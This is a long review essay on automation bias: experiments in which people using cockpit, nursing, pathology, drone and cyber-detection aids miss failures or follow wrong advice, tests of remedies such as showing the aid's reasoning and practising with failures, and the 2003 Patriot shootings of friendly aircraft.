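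Another likely reason is that only some participants could check the advice against something they could see. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had disappeared, and no observation could settle the cadets' moral dilemma, but the Australian trainees could watch the person on the screen. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people tend to trust what they see over what a machine tells them. The trainees often made the wrong decision about someone holding a camera, so people's confidence may affect whether they follow advice more than their accuracy does. This fits Holbrook's results, in which participants who had been more confident were less likely to give way.

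Dobos and colleagues also suggest that trainees ignored the labels because the instructions had warned them that the labels might be wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's robot also said it was fallible and most participants still deferred to it. The timing of the advice may matter more. People have to respond when a robot contradicts an answer they have just given, but they can overlook a small label in a moving video.

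Whether the AI recommends striking or holding fire may also matter. Holbrook's participants were more willing to change an identification of "enemy" than one of "ally", so the robot's advice could prevent a strike more easily than prompt one. The Israeli personnel's greater reluctance when civilians were at risk fits this pattern. A study in which the AI mostly recommends strikes could therefore find more aversion to its advice than one in which it mostly recommends holding fire, even if people trust the two AIs equally.

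Military training alone can't account for the differences. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice about aircraft better than civilians did, but nearly half of the cadets in the moral study changed their choice after one recommendation. Researchers could test which of these explanations matters most by giving trainees and civilians the same images and varying whether the image stays visible and whether the advice comes before or after a first answer.

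## Experiments in cockpit monitoring and hospital care

Cockpit monitoring experiments can measure omission errors, unlike the experiments in which people answered before seeing any advice. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while scripted automation monitored the gauges. The automation missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch themselves.

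### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 of their participants in what appears to be the first of two experiments in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten minutes. In each one, the pointer on one of four meters shifted away from the middle. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key.

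One group had automation of constant reliability, which caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for half of the group and 9 of every 16 for the other half. A second group had automation that switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

Both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates during ten minutes of manual practice. With the automation running, the group whose automation varied in reliability soon caught over 80% of the malfunctions the automation missed, while the group whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer. The 1993 paper reports that the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

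The manual practice is the closest thing to an unaided baseline here, but it is a weak one. It was short, and the researchers told participants to give all three tasks equal attention. They then told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, though participants still had to supervise the automation. Some of the later neglect of the gauges may therefore have come from following instructions. But both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between them.

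Participants with constant reliability did about equally badly whether the automation missed two of the 16 malfunctions or seven. Someone dividing their attention efficiently should check the gauges more often when the automation misses nearly half the faults. Neglecting the gauges also brought no measurable benefit, because the two groups steered and managed fuel about equally well. Both findings count against the view that these participants were dividing their attention efficiently. However, each half of the constant-reliability group had only about six people, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

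Missing more of the automation's failures does not necessarily mean missing more malfunctions overall. If the automation catches a share r of them and the person catches a share c of the rest, then:

Share caught by either = r + (1 − r)c

When the automation detects 87.5% of malfunctions, a person who never looks at the gauges leaves only one in eight undetected. When it detects 56%, the person's contribution matters more. If people working alone would catch 80% (an invented figure), the person and the automation together do worse than that when the person catches fewer than about 54% of the malfunctions the automation misses. With highly reliable automation, the main danger comes when it stops working altogether. In the experiment, the two groups' combined detection rates differed most after the researchers switched the automation off.

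### Why the other tasks matter

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people who had no steering or fuel to manage. These people caught the automation's misses very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant or changing.

The likely reason is that checking the gauges no longer took time from anything else. A person following a moving target with a joystick has to look away from it to read a meter, and may steer worse for a moment for only a small chance of finding a fault. Someone with no other task can check the meter without that risk. Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model predicts this difference. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), adds that both experts and novices show complacency, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

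In another experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had software take over one of them for ten minutes. When the software took over steering or fuel, people watching the gauges by hand responded faster to malfunctions. They also seemed to detect more of them, though that gain fell just short of statistical significance. The benefits shrank with practice. Automating the competing tasks therefore helped people monitor, much as an imperfect autopilot had helped the Illinois drone pilots.

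Malfunctions occurred about every 38 seconds in these experiments, and even the better automation missed one every five minutes. A real supervisor may wait weeks for a failure, and the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites concern displays on which little happens. The experiments therefore do not show that a person whose only job is to watch an automated system will watch it well.

### The same events with and without an aid

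In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment centred on comparing people's performance with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of this kind for cockpit tasks. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what is evidently the same experiment.

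Eighty students each completed eight trials lasting just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when a gauge entered a red zone. Half also had a scripted aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

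| Measure | No aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of 6 events that the aid did not announce | 0.18 (3%) | 2.44 (41%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | – | 3.92 (65%) |
| Correct responses, out of 88 events that the aid got right | 71.85 (82%) | 83.03 (94%) |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The first row shows omission errors on identical events, and the difference is very large. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six means 59%, which agrees with Aviation Today's figure of 41% for errors.)

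The second row has no unaided rate because the unaided students received no instructions from the aid. The other figures still allow an estimate of how they handled those events. They responded correctly to 71.85 of the 88 ordinary events and noticed 5.82 of the six unannounced ones. Their total was 83.68 correct responses, which leaves about six for the remaining six events, so they must have got practically all of those right. On the 12 events where the aid failed, unaided students therefore scored about 11.8 and aided students about 5.6.

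The aid still improved performance overall because it was right 88% of the time. It raised performance by about 13 percentage points on events it got right and lowered it by about 52 points on events it got wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the aided group would have fallen below the unaided baseline once the aid was wrong on more than about one event in five.

That break-even point depends on which events the aid gets wrong. The unaided students did much better on the 12 events where the aid failed than on the other 88, where they scored only 82%. Scoring explains part of this, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button. The 12 events may also have been easier. Unaided students could hardly have done better on them, so an aid that failed on harder events would probably have done less harm.

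The aided students underestimated the aid. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. They answered that question after the session, though, so some may have been trying to explain their own behaviour. The aid did not make the work feel easier or significantly improve joystick tracking.

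These were students, but Aviation Today also reports an experiment with pilots. They flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays resembling those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely reported a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

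No pilots flew that scenario without the alerting system, so there is no unaided group for comparison. Aviation Today mentions another team's study that did compare equipment. A quarter of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with three quarters of the crews whose checklists sensed the aircraft's state automatically. The article doesn't give the number of crews, so it is hard to know how reliable this difference is.

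### Nurses and intensive-care patients

Hospital early-warning tools do a similar job to the cockpit aids, but they usually give a degree of risk instead of an instruction. Morey, Rayo and Woods tested one in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* and later described in their AI Frontiers article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10.

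The researchers compared four conditions: no AI, an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, AI annotations marking the vital signs most relevant to the patient's condition, and both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

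These percentages are changes in how well participants' ratings separated patients who were having an emergency from those who were not, rather than error rates. Good ratings show high concern for the first group and low concern for the second. Suppose that unaided ratings average 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. Doing 60% better would widen the gap to 4.8 points. Doing 100% worse would reduce it to zero, so the ratings would no longer indicate who was in danger. Doing 120% worse would reverse it, with concern 0.6 points higher for the patients who were not in danger.

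An average can hide this. If nine cases in ten had good predictions that widened the gap by 60%, and one in ten had a misleading prediction that narrowed it by 108%, the gap would still widen by about 43% on average. (The mix of cases is invented, and 60% and 108% are the midpoints of the two ranges.) A hospital that saw only the average would have good reason to buy the tool, and wouldn't know that in one case in ten, nurses could no longer tell an emergency from a routine patient.

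The loss also occurred in cases where nurses needed no help. The AI struggled with some patients whom participants judged easily when working alone. The nurses and the AI should have been able to cover for each other's weaknesses, but only if the nurses could tell when to disregard the AI. According to the researchers, participants could not do so reliably.

Morey, Rayo and Woods think the AI changed how participants reasoned about patients, and argue that participants were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to it. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from a rating of concern how the person arrived at it. A simpler possibility is that a percentage converts easily into a score from 1 to 10, so a predicted risk of 20% suggests a rating of about 2. This can't be the full explanation, because the annotations shifted ratings in the same direction without giving a number. The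 cases were also historical, so participants couldn't examine the patients as a nurse at the bedside could.

### Pathologists who answered twice

A study of pathologists shows the same split between average performance and particular mistakes, and also counts the mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 professionals, nearly all qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

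The AI was a trained model that made its own errors. The researchers trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and also used it on images from other collections. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of a 25% tumour-cell threshold as the true value. That threshold is the minimum for a common kind of DNA sequencing. If a pathologist overestimates a sample that is below it, they may send the sample for a test that then misses a mutation.

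In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, the pathologist switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a wrong first answer and 38 overturned a right one. The 38 harmful switches are 7% of all aided judgements, which is lower than the misuse rate because the 560 include many where the AI was right or the pathologist had already made the same mistake.

The average error still fell when people used the AI rather than working alone, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

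These results are compatible because pathologists could move part of the way toward the AI's estimate. Suppose one sample has 20% tumour cells, and the pathologist first estimates 22% and the AI 36%. A second sample has 60%, and the estimates are 40% and 70%. If the pathologist moves halfway to the AI's estimate each time, the revised estimates are 29% and 55%. The average error falls from 11 percentage points to 7, but the estimate for the first sample is now on the wrong side of the threshold.

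The pathologists seem to have roughly split the difference between their own first estimates and the AI's. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues call this pull toward the AI's number "anchoring". The model probably overstates the pull somewhat, because a pathologist's second estimate would tend to resemble the AI's even if they had never seen it, since both estimate the same true value. A pull toward the AI also isn't always over-reliance, since averaging two imperfect estimates often reduces error.

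Time pressure did not change the number of harmful switches, which was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread among them, the difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that pathologists moved further toward the AI's estimate when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

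The AI reduced the average error at least as much with the countdown as without it, but the faulty alerts given to the Illinois drone pilots were useful only in quiet periods. The type of aid may explain the difference, since a pathologist can use a number on the screen immediately, whereas a pilot who doubts an alarm has to leave one task to check another display.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, which should have protected them from its mistakes but may also have made them miss some of its good advice. Participants were more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more for the judgements they were surest of.

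The fixed order of the two rounds is the main weakness of the study. Everyone worked without the AI first, and nobody assessed the images twice without it. A pathologist whose first estimate was 24% might well say 27% two weeks later with no advice, so the AI probably did not cause all 38 harmful switches or all 29 helpful ones. Practice could also explain some of the improvement in average error. Two rounds are too few to show whether regular use of AI weakens a specialist's skill. Other researchers have studied that question in doctors who perform colonoscopies.

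### Testing people and AI together

In their AI Frontiers article, Morey, Rayo and Woods propose Joint Activity Testing, a way of finding these losses before an organisation adopts an aid. The testers choose realistic cases of varying difficulty, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it does badly. People work through the cases with the AI, and the testers report how well people did at each level of AI performance instead of combining the results into one score. To show harm, the test also needs people working on the same cases without the AI, as in the nursing experiment.

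The article contrasts this with testing the AI by itself, which can't show how its errors affect the people using it. It also criticises the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Both call for human oversight, but according to the article neither examines how an AI changes the decisions of the person overseeing it.

To decide whether to use an aid, an organisation also needs to know how often the AI does badly in ordinary use, because the testers choose how many bad cases to include in such a test. Given the gains and losses in Skitka's experiment, an aid that is wrong on 12% of events would raise overall accuracy by about five points, but one that is wrong on 25% would lower it by about three. The organisation then has to weigh the errors by their consequences.

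Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that their proposal has practical drawbacks. Testing people takes longer than running a model on stored cases, and it requires expertise in both the job and statistics. Testers can also include only the failures they know about, so the researchers warn against simply patching each fault that a test reveals. They recommend helping professionals to recognise and recover from failures that nobody foresaw.

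A harder problem is that including many AI failures may put participants on their guard. In the 1993 flight simulation, people whose automation became noticeably less reliable in every other ten-minute period caught far more of its misses than people whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout. Nurses who see several bad predictions in ten cases may likewise become more careful than nurses who have used a dependable tool for a year. A short test could therefore underestimate the harm from a rare failure. Testers could reduce this problem by giving participants a long run of good advice before the first bad case, but that would make an already slow method slower.

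## Experiments that try to correct reliance

If an aid is doing harm, an organisation can change it or retrain its users. Moving the alert threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms, so researchers have looked for remedies that help people tell good advice from bad. They have shown operators the aid's reasoning or confidence, switched help on only when performance drops, and exposed trainees to failures.

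The formula for aided accuracy can be used to judge the results. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, cutting misuse by 20 percentage points does not improve overall accuracy if disuse rises by five points.

### Showing the adviser's reasoning

The experiment described earlier, in which 193 participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles, is one of a series from the University of Western Australia. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. The three scores have weights that depend on the mission, such as 45%, 45% and 10%. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as thunderstorms, change its scores. The scripted adviser sometimes recommends the wrong vehicle because it overlooks a hazard or miscalculates its effect.

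In the 193-person experiment, Gegoff and colleagues showed everyone the adviser's final scores as bar graphs. Half of the participants also saw how the adviser had reached those scores, with a symbol for each hazard it had counted and the amount it had added or subtracted. An overlooked hazard had no symbol, so these participants could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

With the fuller display, disuse was no longer significantly higher for the 65% reliable adviser than for the 90% reliable one.

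The fuller display did not reduce misuse. When the adviser was 90% reliable, participants accepted 35% of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 33% with the basic one. When the adviser was 65% reliable, they accepted 24% with the fuller display. People who have found an adviser dependable may not bother to compare its graph with the map, although Gegoff and colleagues could not rule out that participants looked and misunderstood. The 90% reliable adviser gave each participant at most 12 wrong recommendations, so these rates are coarse.

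With the fuller display, correct decisions took 13.5 seconds, compared with 18.0 seconds with the basic one, and participants rated their workload slightly lower.

The experiment used an unusually strict measure of disuse. Participants succeeded only if they accepted a correct recommendation and also judged correctly whether the adviser's information was accurate. The fuller display made that judgment easier, so some of the improvement may have come from participants spotting errors better rather than rejecting good advice less often. A later experiment avoided this problem.

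### Showing the adviser's confidence

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, counted only whether people accepted or rejected the advice. The 131 students each completed 200 missions with an adviser that was right 75% of the time. The adviser showed its full reasoning in half of the missions and little more than the weights in the other half.

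For 67 of the students, the adviser also labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate.

| What the adviser showed | Disuse | Misuse | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little reasoning, no confidence label | 15% | 28% | 82% |
| Little reasoning, confidence label | 13% | 28% | 83% |
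| Full reasoning, no confidence label | 9% | 27% | 87% |
| Full reasoning, confidence label | 9% | 27% | 87% |

Full reasoning again reduced disuse, from 15% to 9%, and left misuse almost unchanged from 28%. If the students had simply become more willing to agree with the advice, signal detection theory predicts that misuse would have risen to about 39%. It did not, so the display must have helped them tell right advice from wrong.

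Without the full reasoning, the adviser may not have improved the students' accuracy and may have slightly reduced it. In 20 practice missions before the experiment, the students chose correctly 83% of the time on their own, about the same as they later did with an adviser that showed little reasoning. The practice was short, so their unaided accuracy had probably risen by the time they used the adviser.

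The confidence labels made no overall difference to either error, but the students responded to them. Disuse was 9% and misuse 36% for recommendations labelled "highly" confident, compared with 13% and 26% for those labelled "somewhat" confident. The label therefore reduced one error but increased the other, and the two effects cancelled out. The students also took longer over the "somewhat" confident recommendations, about 12.0 seconds compared with 10.3 for the "highly" confident ones.

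Confidence labels might work better if they separated good advice from bad more sharply. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which confidence information made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time in that study, so a pilot could gain by doing the opposite, and some pilots reported rejecting all of it. In the vehicle task, a "somewhat" confident recommendation was still right 60% of the time, so rejecting it automatically would have been a mistake.

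### Information without a recommendation

If recommendations discourage people from thinking for themselves, an aid might do better by showing its analysis and leaving the choice to the operator. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without, and the researchers balanced the order. One group of 46 saw no analysis from the system, so they had no help at all in the missions without recommendations. Those missions are the nearest thing to an unaided baseline in the vehicle experiments.

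Across all the groups, students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, so students with recommendations did better than either students or the adviser alone. They also decided about a second faster and reported no more workload.

The gain is less clear for students who saw no analysis. They scored about 83% alone and 85% with a recommendation, but these figures are inferred from the published averages, and rounding makes each uncertain by two or three points. Students who saw some analysis scored 86% without recommendations and 91% with them. The analysis made a significant difference only when students also received a recommendation, but a direct test did not confirm that its benefit depended on the recommendation.

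Removing the recommendation made students examine the analysis slightly more carefully. They correctly judged whether the analysis was accurate in 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. This gain of less than one mission in 60 does not make up for the four-point loss in accuracy.

This experiment also shows that seeing reasoning slows people down, which the experiment with 193 people could not show because everyone in it saw some reasoning. Showing the full calculation slowed correct decisions somewhat, from 14.2 seconds with no analysis to 15.7 seconds, but showing only the final scores slowed them more, to 19.9 seconds.

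In all these experiments, participants learned after every mission whether they had chosen correctly, and usually whether the adviser had been right. A drone supervisor may not find out for days, if ever, and so would have more trouble learning when to disregard the adviser.

### Letting people choose what to see

People might read an explanation more carefully if they have asked for it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let 73 participants decide before some missions whether to see the adviser's full reasoning. For the other missions, the researchers decided for them.

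When they had the choice, participants asked for the full reasoning in only 39% of missions, although it appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen. Twelve participants never asked for it. Participants asked more often when they expected a mission to be difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

People did not check more when the penalty was higher, which counts against the idea that they skip checks because they are sensibly saving effort. But in an earlier experiment with a similar task and the same kind of penalty, people did check more, so the evidence is mixed.

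Disuse was 12% with limited reasoning, 8% with full reasoning and 9% when participants chose. Misuse did not differ significantly, though it was lowest with limited reasoning and highest with full reasoning. Neither full reasoning nor the freedom to choose made people better at telling right advice from wrong, and the choice increased their workload. In a second experiment with 88 people and a simpler procedure, choosing again did not improve accuracy, but this time it did not significantly increase workload.

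The researchers then pooled six of their laboratory's experiments on the vehicle task. On average, showing the adviser's full reasoning reduced disuse, sped up decisions and lowered workload, but did not reduce misuse. It is therefore a reasonable remedy for operators who reject too much good advice, but a poor one for those who accept too much bad advice.

### Explanations in conversation

All of these advisers followed a script and displayed their reasoning as simple graphics. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) instead used a trained model that detects cyberattacks on drones, and compared two ways of explaining its outputs.

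They measured appropriate reliance with two fractions, which Schemmer and others proposed in 2022. Both require the person to give a first answer before getting help:

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to match right AI advice ÷ wrong first answers where the AI was right

RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong AI advice ÷ right first answers where the AI was wrong

RAIR (relative AI reliance) measures how often people rely on the AI when it is right and they are wrong. RSR (relative self-reliance) measures how often they rely on themselves when they are right and the AI is wrong. Both are ideally 1. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts the mistakes in these same cases. When there are two possible answers, its over-reliance rate is 1 − RSR and its under-reliance rate is 1 − RAIR.

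Like the formulas in Raees and Papangelis's review, these rates exclude every case where the person already agreed with the AI, but they use separate denominators for right and wrong advice.

The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning but did not need experience with drones. Each reviewed 20 alerts after the event. The researchers chose the alerts so that the model was right on 14 and wrong on six, and made sure that its stated confidence did not indicate which ones it had got right.

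One group saw only the model's verdict. A second had a dashboard of charts showing which measurements had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The third could ask a large language model questions, and it answered in plain sentences using the same analyses.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
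| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. People who saw only the verdict kept more than half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, while those who could ask questions kept about one in nine. Accuracy still rose, because the AI was right on 70% of the alerts. But anyone who accepted every verdict would also have scored 70%, so the people who could ask questions added almost nothing to the AI's accuracy.

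Trust ratings were nearly identical for the dashboard (4.20) and the conversation (4.23), despite the gap in RSR. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept, whereas the dashboard kept the raw data visible. That is plausible, but they tested only for differences among all three groups, not between the two explanations.

The reliance results are also less certain than they look. The reported test statistics are several times larger than the published averages and spreads would normally produce with 57 people. This may be because the analysis treated several scores from each person as independent. The rise in RAIR is the most doubtful of these results. The accuracy result does not have this problem. Since every group saw the AI's verdicts, the experiment measures the effect of adding explanations and can't show whether the AI itself helped.

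Nguyen and colleagues recommend, but did not test, "cognitive forcing functions", which make people stop and think before they accept advice. For example, an operator might have to match the AI's claim to a trend in a chart before confirming a response. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts of this kind in AI-assisted writing, where participants had to spot errors in the AI's plans and drafts. Some participants got prompts about the plan's assumptions, some got what-if prompts, and others got both or neither. Prompts about assumptions worked better than what-if prompts, but no kind of prompt was significantly better than none. Writing also differs from drone monitoring, where an operator who stops to think may neglect another drone.

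### Switching help on when performance drops

Adaptive automation changes when people get help, not what the aid tells them. In principle, it supports operators who are overloaded and lets the others keep practising the task themselves. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested it with 16 young adults on a simulated reconnaissance mission.

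Participants identified targets from an aerial drone, directed a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio calls and watched a map for icons that moved. Each completed 12 missions of about five minutes. In some missions, they did all the tasks by hand. In others, software took over target identification halfway through, whatever their performance. In the adaptive missions, it took over at the same point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements by then.

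| Measure | By hand | Help for everyone | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The missions done by hand provide a true unaided baseline, and results were clearly better with either kind of help. The benefit appeared mainly in the participants' other work, as it had when an autopilot relieved the Illinois drone pilots. Adaptive help also produced better results than help given to everyone on icon movements and workload, though not significantly on the questions.

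The advantage of adaptive help is hard to explain, because participants received almost the same help in both conditions. The software switched on for all 16 people when the radio task was demanding, and when the task was easier it stayed off for only three people in the first round and one in the second. Help came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. Withholding it in the other four could hardly have raised the average by 15 percentage points, so chance or an unnoticed difference between the conditions may be responsible. A fairer test would set the threshold so that about half of the participants got help.

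Parasuraman and colleagues did not measure misuse or disuse. They analysed target identification only for the first half of each mission, before the software took over, so their results can't show whether participants would have caught its mistakes. An aid that switches on when people are overloaded is active when they have the least time to check it. If the aid makes mistakes, adaptive help could increase misuse while reducing workload.

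### Practising with failures

Training can change how people use an aid without altering the aid. Military training may have made the West Point cadets harder to mislead, but they had not practised with a failing aid. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the aid failed to announce, while the others were only told that the aid might fail.

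Experiencing the misses made people check more for faults when no alarm sounded, and they made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors. They seem to have learned that this aid could miss a fault, rather than that automation in general can be wrong. Training to prevent both kinds of error would probably have to include wrong diagnoses as well as missed alarms, though these results can't show whether that would work.

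*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results for commission errors fit that conclusion, but the drop in omission errors suggests that it is too broad. In this experiment, training helped only when participants experienced failures rather than just being told about them.

The effect of a failure may also depend on when it happens. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether this was the first or second failure they experienced. As in the earlier experiments by Manzey and colleagues, failures had a stronger effect than good experiences. A few deliberate failures during training might therefore offset a long period of trouble-free use, but a few failures could also put people off a good aid.

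*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes workplace "reliance drills", in which an investigator secretly adds a mistake to the AI's advice and watches whether the user catches it. A user who accepts the mistake would get a warning, and one who keeps doing so would go on a course. Companies already test their staff in a similar way with fake scam emails.

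In a medical example from Hunter and colleagues, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients and deliberately puts an error in perhaps one draft in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send a draft with a deliberate error, the system blocks it. For military operators who watch for threats, Hunter and colleagues would allow such drills only in a training environment, because a false report in a live operation could kill someone. Training sessions could be long, so that they require the same vigilance as the real job.

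The drills appear to be untested. Hunter and colleagues showed that a language model can be instructed to give a wrong medical answer with a convincing explanation, so mistakes for the drills are easy to produce. They also designed a trial of the drills but did not run it. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two drills with feedback. The group working alone would provide a baseline that most tests of remedies lack.

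The third group's overall score would matter as much as the number of mistakes it caught, because drills could make people too suspicious. Hunter and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest debriefing people after each drill. A more accurate aid leaves less room for overcorrection. If the aid is right 95% of the time, a 20-point fall in misuse raises accuracy by one point, and a rise in disuse of just over one point cancels that gain. Accepting lower overall accuracy could still make sense where following wrong advice is far more dangerous than rejecting right advice.

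A drill also can't detect disuse, since an operator who rejected every recommendation would pass. Failing a drill doesn't prove over-reliance either. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, but an operator who would have made the same mistake without the AI also fails. Investigators could address both problems by also recording how operators respond to correct advice and by having them work through some of the same cases without the AI.

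## Accident reports and studies of people at work

Accident reports and workplace studies show trained people making decisions with real consequences, often under stress that no laboratory could ethically reproduce. But they rarely show how the same people would have performed without the aid, because air-defence crews and railway control centres don't turn off their equipment for the sake of comparison.

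Accident reports also start from a disaster, so they leave out the occasions when people treated an automated aid the same way and nothing went wrong. Investigators who know how a decision turned out can easily judge it by the result. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to tell his superiors that a computerised warning system had reported an American missile launch. The warning was false, and some people credit Petrov with saving the world, as Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*. If the missiles had been real, the same choice would look like a disastrous case of under-reliance.

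### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides interceptor missiles toward threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the shootings to a mix of human and machine failures. Official findings on the Tornado give a step-by-step account of that shooting.

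On 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Its IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which answers coded queries from friendly forces, had failed. According to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database, a power failure had also disabled the cockpit warning light, so the two airmen didn't know the IFF had failed. They began a rapid descent from 23,000 feet, about 16 miles from a Patriot battery near the Iraqi border.

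The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming directly toward them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence, killing both airmen instantly.

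The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. US investigators also concluded this, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told the British Parliament that no single cause was to blame. FlightGlobal (2004) lists Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training among the key factors. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

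The crew acted on wrong advice, which makes this a commission error. But they checked the advice, and the failed IFF equipment made the wrong classification look right. The published findings identify little contradictory information that the crew could have seen before firing, so the shooting is weak evidence of automation bias.

The case is stronger that the Army over-relied on Patriot when it decided how crews should use it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the system's performance in the war. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators were trained to trust the system. According to SpaceNews, the panel also criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with that from other sensors.

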